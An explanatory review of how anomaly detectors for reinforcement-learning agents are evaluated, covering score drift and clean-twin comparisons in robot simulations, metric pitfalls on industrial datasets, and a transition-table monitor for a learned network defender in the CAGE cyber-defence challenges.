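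In a live test, a detector may pick up only those consequences. With the stuck engine, the best of eight detectors was a density estimate that scores each state separately, without using the commands. Its AUROC was 0.919 because the lander soon entered unusual states. Such a detector could miss the same fault if the policy compensated for it.

### Scores that rise by themselves

Many anomaly scores drift upwards during a normal episode, as prediction errors often do. Suppose an episode lasts 500 steps, a fault begins at step 167, and the score in a normal run rises steadily from 1 to 6. The table shows the score without a fault, with a fault that doesn't affect the score, and with a fault that adds 0.5 to it.

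| Step | No fault | Fault without effect on the score | Fault that adds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 150 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 300 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 450 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

A common test compares a detector's scores after a fault begins with its scores from earlier in the same run. In the third column, every later score is higher than every earlier one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1 even though the detector has not reacted to the fault.

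OOD-RL-Bench instead compares the faulty run with a clean twin, which has the same policy and random seed but no fault. Both runs score 4.0 at step 300, and the AUROC over all steps after the fault is 0.5, which correctly indicates that the scores distinguish the two runs no better than chance.

Drift can still hide a real effect. In the last column, the faulty run scores 0.5 higher than its twin at every step after the fault began. But the AUROC is only about 0.64, because it pools these steps and so also compares the faulty run's 3.5 at step 200 with the twin's 4.0 at step 300. A detector that corrects for its own drift, as ACTI does, therefore keeps an advantage. This seems fair, since a robot in operation has no twin and a fixed threshold has to work for the whole episode.

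The correction made the largest difference to a detector based on Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly similar trajectories move apart. Its average AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54. When Mittag and colleagues labelled everything after step 166 of entirely clean runs as abnormal, this detector had an AUROC of 0.81, so most of its apparent success came from drift. PEDM's AUROC fell only from 0.935 to 0.874, and it ranked first after the correction. The density estimate had an AUROC of 0.376 on the clean runs because its scores tended to fall over time, so the usual comparison would have understated its performance.

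Drift can also mislead researchers about why a detector works. In a pilot test with one policy and no twins, Mittag and colleagues found that giving their models the robot's actions raised AUROC by 0.09. With twins and more policies, the gain was 0.010.

### Fifteen detectors in six environments

In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues used clean twins to compare ACTI with 14 other detectors. The six environments were the lander, a two-link pendulum, three simulated running robots and a simplified Breakout. Each environment had ten policies, and each policy had its own recordings, trained detectors and thresholds. They treated each policy as one observation when calculating uncertainty, because steps from the same episode are too similar to count as separate evidence.

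The last column of the table shows which detectors appeared to find anomalies in entirely clean runs when the researchers labelled the later part as abnormal. The other figures use clean twins and average over all environments.

| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection | Apparent detection in clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | Forward and backward prediction | 0.958 | 12.8% | Yes |
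| ACTI with occupancy | ACTI plus unusual state-action pairs | 0.957 | 13.0% | No |
| ACTI without actions | Prediction from states alone | 0.949 | 15.0% | No |
| PEDM | Error of the closest of many predictions | 0.917 | 22.0% | Yes |
| Simple forward prediction | Error of a single network | 0.911 | 24.0% | No |
| DEXTER | Many features of a window of readings | 0.905 | 20.6% | No |
| DEXTER with CUSUM | Accumulated DEXTER scores | 0.900 | 28.5% | No |
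| Time-series features | A few statistics of a window | 0.898 | 22.1% | Yes |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of several predictions | 0.864 | 34.5% | No |
| Occupancy | Unusual state-action pairs | 0.862 | 35.0% | No |
| State autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 0.861 | 32.9% | Yes |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average state | 0.827 | 38.5% | Yes |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviations of the readings | 0.740 | 50.5% | Yes |
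| Kernel density | How densely training states surround a state | 0.715 | 60.8% | Yes |
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast similar trajectories separate | 0.630 | 82.9% | Yes |

Eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, the best from earlier work, appeared to detect something in the clean runs. Without twins, the drift would have distorted their results.

Simple forward prediction came within 0.006 of PEDM and was about 350 times faster. For these anomalies, then, PEDM's ensemble and sampling added little.

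In this comparison, CUSUM added up deviations of the raw readings from their average, and a running robot's readings move away from their average with every stride. Its low rank is therefore not evidence against using it on prediction errors, as engineers do in industrial plants. DEXTER's rank also depends on the choice of anomalies, since the tests behind the table did not include the correlated noise it was designed to detect.

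Researchers who test their own detector can make choices that favour it, even unintentionally. Mittag and colleagues reduced this risk by fixing their three main comparisons in advance and choosing the strength of the anomalies before they ran any detector.

### Choosing how strong to make the fault

A fault's strength can largely determine the test result. In the July test, one fault enlarged every movement of the lander by a constant factor. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 at the weakest setting and 0.927 at the strongest, and its false-alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 70% to 17%. A researcher who picked the setting after seeing these results could make PEDM look almost useless or very good.

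For the November comparison, Mittag and colleagues measured how much each setting changed the data, then chose five levels whose effects were roughly 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest they could achieve. They excluded an anomaly from an environment if, for example, its effect shrank at higher settings or the simulation became unstable. In four environments, the effect of delayed readings shrank at higher settings. This may be because readings from a repetitive movement look similar again after a full cycle, so a longer delay may change the data less.

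The table shows how many environments each anomaly qualified in, next to the AUROC of the best detector for it in July.

| Anomaly | How researchers produce it | Best AUROC on the lander, July | Environments where it qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Editing a recording | 0.999 | 6 of 6 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Editing a recording | 0.998 | 6 of 6 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Editing a recording | 0.997 | 6 of 6 |
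| Stuck actuator | Live simulation | 0.919 | 6 of 6 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Editing a recording | 0.999 | 5 of 6 |
| All movements scaled | Live simulation | 0.927 | 3 of 6 |
| Scaling that builds up gradually | Live simulation | 0.869 | 3 of 6 |
| Delayed readings | Editing a recording | 0.697 | 2 of 6 |
| Movements scaled only after one command | Live simulation | 0.636 | 2 of 6 |

The ranking of the 15 detectors uses only the four anomalies that qualified in every environment. Three of these are edits to recordings, and none of the four is among the three hardest anomalies from July. The researchers originally required six qualifying anomalies per environment. They lowered this to four before testing any detector, because six proved unachievable.

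ACTI's score of 0.958 therefore probably overstates how well it detects faults in general. On the lander, ACTI averaged 0.934 over the four common anomalies but only 0.805 with scaled movements and 0.724 when the scaling built up gradually. On the pendulum, no detector exceeded 0.65 when the movements changed only after one command.

The tests were also all simulated, and each run had a single anomaly that began at a fixed step. Real hardware wears out slowly, and several parts may fail together, so the ranking could differ on a real robot.

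### When one alarm counts for a whole attack

Tests on industrial data have a different problem, called point adjustment. If a detector flags any moment of an attack, the evaluation counts every moment of that attack as detected. The reasoning is that a single alert during an attack may be enough for a timely reaction (*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series*, 2022).

But point adjustment also raises the scores of random alarms. Suppose a recording lasts 100,000 seconds and contains ten attacks of 1,000 seconds each. A program that flags 1% of all seconds at random will flag about 100 seconds during attacks and 900 seconds of normal operation. Its precision is 0.10, its recall is 0.01, and its F1 is about 0.02. But it has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing any particular attack completely, so point adjustment counts all 10,000 attack seconds as detected. This raises precision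 to 0.92, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.96.

Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, found almost the same result on real data. With point adjustment, random scores had an F1 of 0.969 on the SWaT water-treatment data and 0.965 on WADI, which would rank among the best published methods. Without it, their F1 fell to 0.216 and 0.109, about what a detector would get by flagging every moment. Across seven published methods, adjusted and unadjusted scores were only weakly correlated. Even without the adjustment, an untrained network did about as well as existing methods.

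*DARTs* (2025) still uses point adjustment for all the results it reports on SWaT and WADI. *PhaseNet++* (2026) does not, but it divides the SWaT recording into windows and counts a whole window as an attack if any moment in it falls within an attack. The two papers' F1 scores on SWaT are therefore not comparable.

Detector rankings also vary between plants. Shi and colleagues compared five detectors, and even before any updates to the estimate of normal, the graph network FuSAGNet came second on SWaT, with an AUROC of 0.848, but fourth on WADI, with 0.458. TranAD, which reconstructs the readings, was worse than chance on SWaT, at 0.428, but ranked third on WADI, at 0.583. All five used the same scoring formula, so they might do better with their own formulas.

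Counting every moment separately can also mislead, because it is hard to determine when an attack begins and ends in the data. *SoK* (2023), a review of 609 papers that propose intrusion detectors for industry, notes that the effects of an attack on SWaT can appear late and continue after it ends. An alarm during the recovery would count as false even though the plant is still behaving abnormally. Each attack in SWaT also happened only once, so the data can't show how reliably a detector would catch the same attack again.

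Several metrics fall between these extremes. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes one that makes the adjustment only if the detector flags a minimum share of the attack, and another that requires an alarm within a set number of steps. If one warning per attack is enough, the paper recommends the composite F-score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the precision calculated over individual moments. In the example above, the random program detects all ten attacks but has a precision of 0.10, so its composite score is 0.18.

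### The best of many attempts

A sound metric can still mislead if researchers try many versions of a detector and report only the best. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested this with detectors that produce random scores. The main test used 250 series, each with one anomaly, usually very short. On each series, Lyu checked whether random scores reached at least 90% of the best result from six real detectors.

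Random scores reached that AUROC on 4% of the series with one attempt per series, and on 60% with the best of 41 attempts. When a series has only one short anomaly, a random score may happen to be high there, which is enough for a high AUROC. But precision stays low because the score is also high at many normal moments. When the metric was the area under the precision-recall curve, the best of 41 attempts reached the target on only 8% of the series.

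Affiliation F1, which gives credit for alarms near an anomaly, was even easier to inflate. The best of three random attempts was enough to inflate it on a quarter of the series. Metrics based on precision were harder to inflate on most of the other datasets, though some of these metrics failed on one dataset. Lyu did not test SWaT or WADI, where longer attacks might change the figures.

### What a sound test reports

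A sound test measures how well a detector ranks abnormal cases above normal ones and, separately, how well its alarms work at a threshold set in advance. In July, Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the highest score in held-out normal data. PEDM had the best AUROC, but because of that threshold it took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. In November they set thresholds at the 95th percentile, and PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps. The environments and anomalies also differed, but much of the improvement probably came from the lower threshold.

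With the lower threshold, about 5% of normal steps trigger an alarm. If those steps were independent, a false alarm would occur every 20 steps on average even without a fault, so a delay of 12.5 steps would be only moderately better than chance. Reporting the time to the first alarm in the clean twins, counted from the same step, would let readers make this comparison.

Testers should measure the false-alarm rate on normal data recorded after the data used to set the threshold, because normal operation can change in between, as it did on SWaT. The number of attacks detected and the number of false alarms per day are more useful to an operator than F1 alone.

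Other researchers also need to know whether the anomalies were edits or live faults, when they began, how strong they were, and who chose that strength and at what stage. They need the number of independently trained policies and attempts behind each figure. Comparing the proposed detector with a random score and with its own simplest version helps show what the added complexity contributes, as the forward-only version did for ACTI.

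Publishing the anomalies makes a test repeatable, but it also lets developers tune new detectors to them. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend testing detectors on types of anomaly their developers have not had access to.

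## A monitor for a reinforcement-learning network defender

A learned agent can also defend a computer network. It reads alerts and inspects and repairs machines while an attacker, whose moves it cannot see, tries to take them over. A new attacker is a dynamics anomaly because the same action in the same state now has different consequences.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024) present a monitor built to detect such changes while the agent runs. They tested it in CAGE Challenge 2, a simulated network for training and comparing defenders. In *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, Le and Stadler (2025) call the challenge the most popular benchmark of its kind and count more than 35 published defence methods for it.

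### The network and the attackers

The network has 13 machines in three subnets and supports a factory. The first contains five user computers. The second contains three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine, and the third contains three operational machines and the operational server, which the factory depends on.

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker that starts with full control of one user computer and tries to reach the operational server. To take over another machine, the attacker has to discover it, identify its services, exploit one of them to get in, and then gain full control, called root access. With root access on the operational server, the attacker can disrupt the factory's operations.

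The defender chooses one of 145 actions at each step. It can analyse a machine in depth, deploy a decoy service that slows the attacker down, remove malicious software, or restore a machine to a known safe state. Removal fails once the attacker has root access. Restoring still works then, except on the computer where the attacker started. However, it interrupts users' work.

The defender's observation consists of 52 bits, four for each machine. Two describe the type of program running and two describe the level of compromise. The observation doesn't include the attacker's actions or what the attacker has learned about the network. Le and Stadler put the number of true states at around 10³⁹.

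At each step, the defender loses

0.1 × (H − 1) + S + R + 10 × D

points, where H and S are the numbers of ordinary machines and servers on which the attacker has root access. R is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and D is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. An attacker that controls one server and two user computers besides its starting point therefore costs the defender 1.2 points per step. The best possible score is 0.

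The challenge has two scripted attackers. B-line starts with the layout of the network and heads straight for the operational server. Meander starts without it and tries to take over every machine in a subnet before moving on.

A defender trained against one attacker may do badly against the other. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity*, trained a defender against B-line in a faster copy of the simulator. It averaged −19.0 against B-line and −104.1 against Meander. A defender described in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) did better, averaging −20.76 against Meander after training only against B-line.

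### A defender built as a behaviour tree

The monitor is part of an agent from an earlier paper, *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* by Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024). The agent uses a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of conditions and actions that it works through from the top at every step. It first checks whether it needs a different strategy. A learned policy for the current strategy then chooses between analysing, deploying a decoy and repairing, and the matching branch carries out the action. Operators can see which branches run, which makes the agent's decisions easier to follow than those of a single large network.

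The agent has one policy trained against the B-line attacker and another trained against Meander. A recurrent network classifies the attacker from the last five observations. Potteiger and colleagues tested it with a third attacker, RedSwitch, which starts as Meander and switches to B-line at a random point between steps 10 and 30, like an intruder who explores before attacking.

Their agent averaged −19.56 over 1,000 episodes. CardiffUni, the winner of the original challenge, averaged −32.03 because it identifies the attacker in the first few steps and never reconsiders. When the agent received the exact moment of the switch from the simulator, it scored −17.84, so the recurrent network must usually have recognised the switch quickly. But the network can only choose between two known attackers, so it would classify a third kind as one of them.

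### Looking up each transition in a table

Samaddar and colleagues judged existing detectors for reinforcement learning, such as PEDM, unsuitable because they are designed for continuous states, such as speeds and joint angles. The bits that describe a network are discrete, and the distance between two states is a poor measure of how much they differ in practice, since a single changed bit can mean that the attacker has gained root access on the operational server. But they didn't test any of these detectors, and the difficulty isn't fundamental, because a neural network can also predict the probability that each bit will be 1.

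The monitor is built from recordings of the trained agent. For each attacker, the recordings cover 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, or a million transitions, and took about 27 hours to collect. A probabilistic neural network stores them, with one unit for each recorded transition and one output for each distinct state. Given a state and an action, the network activates the units that match both exactly. These units show which states followed in the recordings, and how often.

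This is in effect a lookup table. The monitor accepts a transition only if the table contains it and its probability is greater than the threshold ρ. Suppose the table contains 200 cases in which the defender analysed a certain server while the network was in a certain state. The next state was A in 150 cases, B in 48 and C in two. If the next state is now D, the monitor raises an alarm because the table doesn't contain that transition. If it is C, which has a probability of 0.01, the monitor raises an alarm only if ρ is 0.01 or more.

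The table cannot generalise, so a state that differs from a familiar one by a single bit counts as new, just like one that differs by twenty. A table is still workable in CAGE Challenge 2 because the agent encounters only a small fraction of the 2⁵² possible observations. Samaddar and colleagues built a separate table for each attacker because Meander's more random behaviour produced much more varied data.

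### Ten occurrences in a million

The researchers then ran 1,000 episodes against each attacker and counted those with at least one alarm. The attackers were the same as in training, so every alarm was false. In the table's second column, a transition's probability is its share of the million recorded transitions.

| Threshold ρ | Transitions that raise an alarm | Episodes flagged, Meander | Episodes flagged, B-line |
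|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never seen in training | 15 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | Seen 10 times or fewer | 1,000 of 1,000 | 782 of 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | Seen 100 times or fewer | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| 10⁻³ | Seen 1,000 times or fewer | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

A transition that occurred ten times in 10,000 episodes is rare, but there may be thousands of such transitions, and each episode has 100 chances to include one. Samaddar and colleagues tested no threshold between 0 and 10⁻⁵, although raising it from 0 to 10⁻⁶ would have added only the transitions seen exactly once.

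The paper also describes the probability as conditional on the previous state and action, which would give state C in the example above a probability of 2 in 200 instead of 2 in a million. A recorded transition could then have a probability of 10⁻⁵ or less only if its previous state and action had occurred together at least 100,000 times. At most ten state-action pairs can be that common among a million transitions, so the jump from 15 flagged episodes to 1,000 would be hard to explain.

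Samaddar and colleagues used ρ = 0 in all later tests. The monitor then checks only whether a transition has ever occurred in the training data, and one accidental occurrence is enough to make it acceptable. (By the paper's formal definition, which requires a probability below the threshold, nothing would ever be OOD at ρ = 0. The algorithm also flags probabilities equal to the threshold.)

Fifteen flagged episodes in 100,000 steps is an average of one every 6,667 steps. That interval is nearly five days if each step takes a minute, but less than two hours if each step takes a second.

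The true rate may be higher. Every Meander episode contained a transition that had occurred at most ten times in training, but only 15 contained one that had never occurred. When rare events turn up this often, a new sample usually also contains many events that the old one missed. Some test episodes may have used the same random seeds as training episodes and so repeated parts of them, which could explain the low count. The paper doesn't say whether the seeds were new.

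Many of the additional alarms at higher thresholds may also have been for harmless events. The paper gives a reward of −1.2 for B-line at ρ = 0. That is too high for a whole episode, since even the best entries in the challenge lost more than 11 points to B-line over 100 steps, so it is probably the reward at the flagged step. The median reward moved towards 0 at higher thresholds, which would mean that most of the newly flagged steps brought the defender only small penalties.

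### Restoring a safe state before changing policy

Samaddar and colleagues then tested the monitor with RedSwitch. They report that it raised an alarm one step after the attacker switched from Meander to B-line. The agent responded by restoring the affected machine to a safe state, and changed to its B-line policy in the next step.

The restoring step was necessary because, by the time of the switch, Meander may have taken over machines that B-line would have ignored. The B-line policy and its table come from episodes in which this never happened, so even the right policy starts in an unfamiliar state. Without the restoring step, the agent still changed policy, but the network kept moving into unseen states and the alarms continued. With it, each of the 1,000 episodes had 0 to 2 OOD transitions.

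The zeros are hard to reconcile with immediate detection. If the attacker switched in every episode, the monitor missed the switch in any episode with zero OOD transitions. The paper doesn't report how many such episodes there were. Some misses would be unsurprising, because B-line's first moves may be ones Meander could have made in the same situation.

Fewer alarms also don't prove that the attacker did less damage, since restoring a machine resets its bits to familiar values. The paper reports only the number of OOD transitions, and doesn't compare the defender's score with and without the restoring step, which would show whether the step was worth interrupting users. It also doesn't separate the monitor's contribution from that of the recurrent network that already recognised switches.

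*Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Neema and colleagues, 2026) keeps the monitor and adds networks that infer the attacker's hidden actions. Over 10,000 steps with each attacker, it reports 82 steps with a root-level compromise for Meander, 903 for B-line and 724 for RedSwitch. If the switch comes at step 20 on average and the compromises are spread evenly over each episode, a defender unaffected by the switch would have about 0.2 × 82 + 0.8 × 903 = 739 such steps against RedSwitch. This rough comparison suggests that the agent as a whole copes well with the switch.

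The added networks could help an operator interpret an alarm. They identified both the attacker's last action and its target machine 95% of the time for B-line, 78% for Meander and 84% for RedSwitch.

In the last test of the 2024 paper, the researchers removed the B-line policy, its table and the branch that selects a strategy, so that B-line became an unknown attacker. The monitor again detected the switch, and it flagged many more OOD transitions per episode than with a known attacker. If alarms persist after a restore, an operator could therefore infer that the agent has no suitable policy. Samaddar and colleagues intend such cases to go to human experts, but they didn't test this handover.

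### One simulator and two scripted attackers

All these results come from one simulator, which has errors. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found that some decoys didn't work as intended, some break-ins were missing from the defender's observations, and only certain exploits reliably affected the reward. A table built from this simulator includes these errors as normal behavior, so correcting the simulator could cause false alarms.

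Small design choices in the simulator also affect results. For example, the defender always moves before the attacker. When McFadden and colleagues reversed the order, a trained defender's average score fell from −17.2 to −72.7. They didn't study the monitor, but the order of moves would also affect which transitions it receives. In a real network, attackers and defenders don't act in a fixed order.

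The scenario also has no ordinary users. On a real network, people log in, install software and restart machines, so a monitor that treats every unseen transition as abnormal would probably raise false alarms all day. The problem would get worse on larger networks, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than anyone can record them.

The attackers are an even weaker test. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 25 specialists, warns that training against simplistic or predictable attackers produces brittle defenders. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) shows that a learned attacker can be much stronger. B-line and Meander never disrupted the operational server when CardiffUni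 or KEEP, a more recent defender, protected the network, but an attacker trained against CardiffUni disrupted the server on 66% of steps using only the original actions.

KEEP withstood an attacker limited to the original actions. The researchers then gave the attacker a stealthier exploit, which the defender detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. With this exploit, the attacker disrupted the server on 71% of steps. Retraining KEEP against this attacker reduced that share to 8%.

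Potteiger and colleagues didn't test the monitor against these attackers. The stealthy exploit would probably be hard to detect, because 90% of its break-ins trigger no alert. The monitor's training data also included undetected break-ins, since the original exploit escaped detection 5% of the time. At ρ = 0, the monitor raises no alarm for a visible transition that is already in the table, however often that transition now occurs.

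Samaddar and colleagues report no missed-detection rate for any attacker and don't compare the monitor with another detector. Comparing it with a detector that uses a table of single states would show whether looking at transitions helps. Samaddar and colleagues also acknowledge that the same attacker could behave differently on a real testbed. Testbed evaluations are possible, since Nyberg, Sommestad and Buhaiu (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, evaluated learned defenders on Crate, a network for cyber-defence exercises at Sweden's defence research agency. Running the monitor on a similar network, with simulated staff doing ordinary work, would give a more realistic false-alarm rate.

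## Which methods carry over to learned security agents

Most of the detectors for robots and industrial plants rely on conditions that a computer network may not provide. A tank follows the same physical laws every day, a robot arm can repeat a grasp a thousand times, and a drone can often land when its situation is uncertain. The table lists what each family of methods relies on and how far a network provides it. The entries are inferences from how the methods work, except for a transition check that Samaddar and colleagues tested in a small simulated network.

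| Family | What it relies on | What a network provides | What could carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals from a process model | A stable physical law | Few fixed laws, and software that an intruder may control | Adding up small deviations |
| Scores on inputs | Normal data that resemble the calibration data | Staff, software and machines that keep changing | Thresholds from whole days of recent data |
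| Transition checks | A dense sample of normal transitions | Far more possible states than anyone can record | Checks on a few machines at a time |
| Tests on task performance | A measurable cost and independent trials | Visible outages but mostly hidden intrusions | Tests in simulators and exercises |
| Monitors of a policy's plans | Several planned or sampled actions to compare | Defenders that usually choose one action at a time | Repeated sampling of the same decision |

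The biggest difference from robotics is that an attacker can study a detector and choose a shift that it misses, whereas friction doesn't change in response to a detector.

### Attackers that exploit the defender

CAGE Challenge 4 is a larger successor to the simulator in which Samaddar and colleagues tested their monitor. Five agents each defend part of a network while simulated users work on it, and the layout varies between episodes. The team loses points when users cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts a system.

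*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, November 2026) audits the challenge and two defenders with public code. KEEP represents the network as a graph of connected machines, and H-MARL uses an expert rule to choose between several learned policies. Over 100 episodes against the standard scripted attacker, KEEP averaged −187 points and H-MARL −136. The researchers then wrote another attacker, Wrecker, which has the same actions as the standard one but gains full control of machines sooner and spends more of its time disrupting them. Against Wrecker, KEEP's score fell to −1,116 and H-MARL's to −843.

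KEEP lost fewer points against seven of the eight other new scripted attackers than against the standard one, and only 99 against the mildest. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar attacker would therefore often raise an alarm while KEEP was doing well.

Wrecker mainly changes how often the attacker makes familiar moves. A transition table that accepts anything it has recorded once could miss much of this change, unless Wrecker also produced new combinations of compromised machines. Adding up evidence over many steps could work better. When the standard attacker has limited access to a machine and has not yet scanned that machine's subnet, it tries to gain full control half the time and scans the subnet the other half. Wrecker tries to gain full control 90% of the time. A test can add ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 to a running total for each attempt at full control and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for each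 scan. Against Wrecker, the total rises by 0.37 per choice on average, so after about 19 choices the observed sequence is typically about 1,000 times as likely under Wrecker as under the standard attacker.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the defender can observe every choice and already knows Wrecker's habits. An attacker who knew about the test could also avoid detection by keeping to the usual proportions, but would then have to give up the faster takeover. The test would still limit the damage, much as CUSUM limits stealthy attacks on a plant's sensors.

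Attackers can also learn a defender's weaknesses by practising against it. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to propose attack strategies, which a second model turned into programs. The training reward depended on how well each program did against a fixed defender. These attackers increased the losses of four CAGE 4 defenders by an average of 628%. The score of a retrained copy of KEEP fell from −202 to −2,084. In another simulator, the attacker learned to give up on a machine after repeated failures, which helped it avoid decoys.

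Masukawa and colleagues did not include an OOD detector. But if an attacker can learn through training to avoid decoys, it could probably learn to avoid alarms too, provided it can find out or guess when an alarm sounds. This is an inference, though it fits the concealment attacks that Erba and colleagues demonstrated against industrial detectors. A detector's results against attackers that never trained against it may therefore greatly overstate how well it would protect a real network.

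### Networks and users that keep changing

Engineers have to learn most of what counts as normal on a network from recordings, because fixed rules cover only part of it. A cable has a maximum capacity, and a machine behind a working firewall block should receive no traffic from other subnets, but no rule determines how many people log in after lunch. The recordings become outdated as people change how they work, and an intruder may control the software that writes the logs.

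Nyberg and colleagues measured how ordinary work affects alerts on their exercise network of 37 virtual machines. With no attacker present, their alert rules falsely reported each type of attack step in an average of 1.7% of time steps without simulated users and 3.3% with them. The higher rate is about eight false reports of each type in two hours. A threshold based on the quiet network could therefore cause about twice as many false alarms during office hours.

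Conformal calibration could still be useful if engineers calibrate on whole days of normal work and recalibrate when conditions change. As with robot episodes, limiting false alarms to 5% of days would take at least 19 normal days. But those days may include an undetected intrusion. An attacker could also trigger alarms to make the defender shut down healthy machines.

Ordinary changes to a network can also make the defender itself fail. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, designed KEEP to avoid this problem. In CAGE Challenge 2, they shuffled the order in which machines appear in the defender's input. The scores of two graph-based versions changed by less than 2%, while the score of a version that expects each machine in a fixed position fell from about −57 to −1,951, barely better than choosing actions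 at random. Adding eight user machines caused problems for the graph-based versions too. Dudman (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, also used graphs and deployed a single trained agent on network segments of different sizes and layouts.

A transition table with a fixed list of machines would probably flag nearly every state after such a reordering, although KEEP would defend the network as well as before. A detector could avoid this by using the same graph as the defender, or by checking each machine together with its neighbours. The second option would also leave engineers fewer transitions to record, but it could miss an attack that is visible only across the whole network, such as one attempted login on each of a hundred machines.

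A weaker attacker can be more dangerous than a stronger one if the defender is unprepared for it. King and colleagues made the two scripted attackers in CAGE Challenge 2 skip half of their turns at random. Their defender did about as well as before or better, but CardiffUni's losses rose by up to 1,982% because it responded to the slowed Meander attacker with its policy for B-line. In *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022), all of the defenders did worse against an unfamiliar attacker, even though it was less efficient than the attackers in training. The defenders also did worse on unfamiliar networks.

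The slow attackers choose the same moves as before but wait longer between them, so a detector would have to monitor timing to notice them. A patient human intruder might wait for days between moves.

Training against more varied attackers helps, but it can make a defender worse against a particular one. McFadden and colleagues trained one defender on two scripted attackers, B-line and Meander, and another only on Meander. Against B-line, the defender with mixed training averaged −40.2 and the Meander specialist −79.0. Against Meander, the defender with mixed training averaged −79.2 and the specialist −61.0. McFadden and colleagues also reviewed 66 papers. In 36 of them, researchers dealt only partly or not at all with conditions that change over time, most often because they assumed a fixed attacker.

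Attack agents can also perform worse when their environment changes. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved trained attackers between simulators without retraining them. The attackers' performance did not drop between closely matched simulators, but in a harder case their win rate fell from 60.5% in the original simulator to 45.2% in the new one.

### Measuring the defender's losses

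A test on task performance may need a lot of data. Suppose an operator knows KEEP's average score in training exactly, scores can vary over a range of 3,000 points, and the test has 96% confidence. Under the interval test of Farid and colleagues, the number of episodes n needed to detect a given fall in the average score is

n > ln(25) / (2 × (fall / 3,000)²)

Wrecker lowered KEEP's score by 928 points. Detecting a fall of that size takes about 17 episodes, while detecting a 50-point fall takes about 5,800. If each of an episode's 500 steps lasted 30 seconds, as on the Swedish exercise network, 17 episodes would take three days and 5,800 would take almost three years.

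The real range is wider. Rice and colleagues report −6,593 for a defender that does nothing and −22 for KEEP's best single episode. With that range, the same falls would take about 81 and 27,800 episodes.

Hoeffding's inequality, however, allows for the worst possible spread of scores within the range, and KEEP's scores vary much less. Against the standard attacker, their standard deviation is about 63 points. If averages of these scores followed a normal distribution, five episodes would be enough to detect a 50-point fall at the same confidence. A practical test would need more than five because a few scenarios have very erratic results. In one, repeated runs had a standard deviation of 335 points. Even so, the test would probably need far fewer than 5,800 episodes.

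KEEP draws each action from a learned probability distribution, so the same scenario can unfold in many ways. Across 100 scenarios, each repeated with different random draws, the draws accounted for 88.9% of the variation between episodes. One bad episode is therefore weak evidence of a new attacker. Always choosing the most probable action removes this randomness, but it lowered KEEP's average score to −552.

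These calculations also assume that episodes are independent, and the simulator resets the network after each one. In a real network, an intrusion may continue for weeks, so poor results on one day may carry over to the next.

A more basic problem is that a real defender rarely observes its true losses. The simulator computes the score from the true state of every machine, but Hicks and colleagues note that defenders almost never know the complete state of a real network. They also note that security goals are difficult to express as a single number. An operator can measure how long a service was down, but data theft may cause no outage.

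Alerts are a poor substitute for the true state. In one of the audit's tests against Wrecker, machines with an unresolved alert were compromised 28% of the time, compared with 20% for all defended machines. Machines had no such alert for more than half of the time they were compromised. Operators could still use the test in simulators and exercises, where they know what the attacker did, but the results would cover only the attackers they thought to include.

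### What it costs to act on an alarm

A network defender has no fallback as safe as pausing a robot arm, because the attacker can continue while the defender waits. Doing nothing gave by far the worst score in CAGE 4, but it was sometimes the best choice on the Swedish exercise network.

Nyberg and colleagues ran two-hour attacks there and added up the costs of compromised machines and of machines that the defender shut down or isolated. One attacker took a direct route to a payroll server, and the other explored more widely. The table shows the average total cost with simulated users present; lower is better.

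| Defender | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Rule that acts on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned defender, trained without false alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learned defender, trained with false alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

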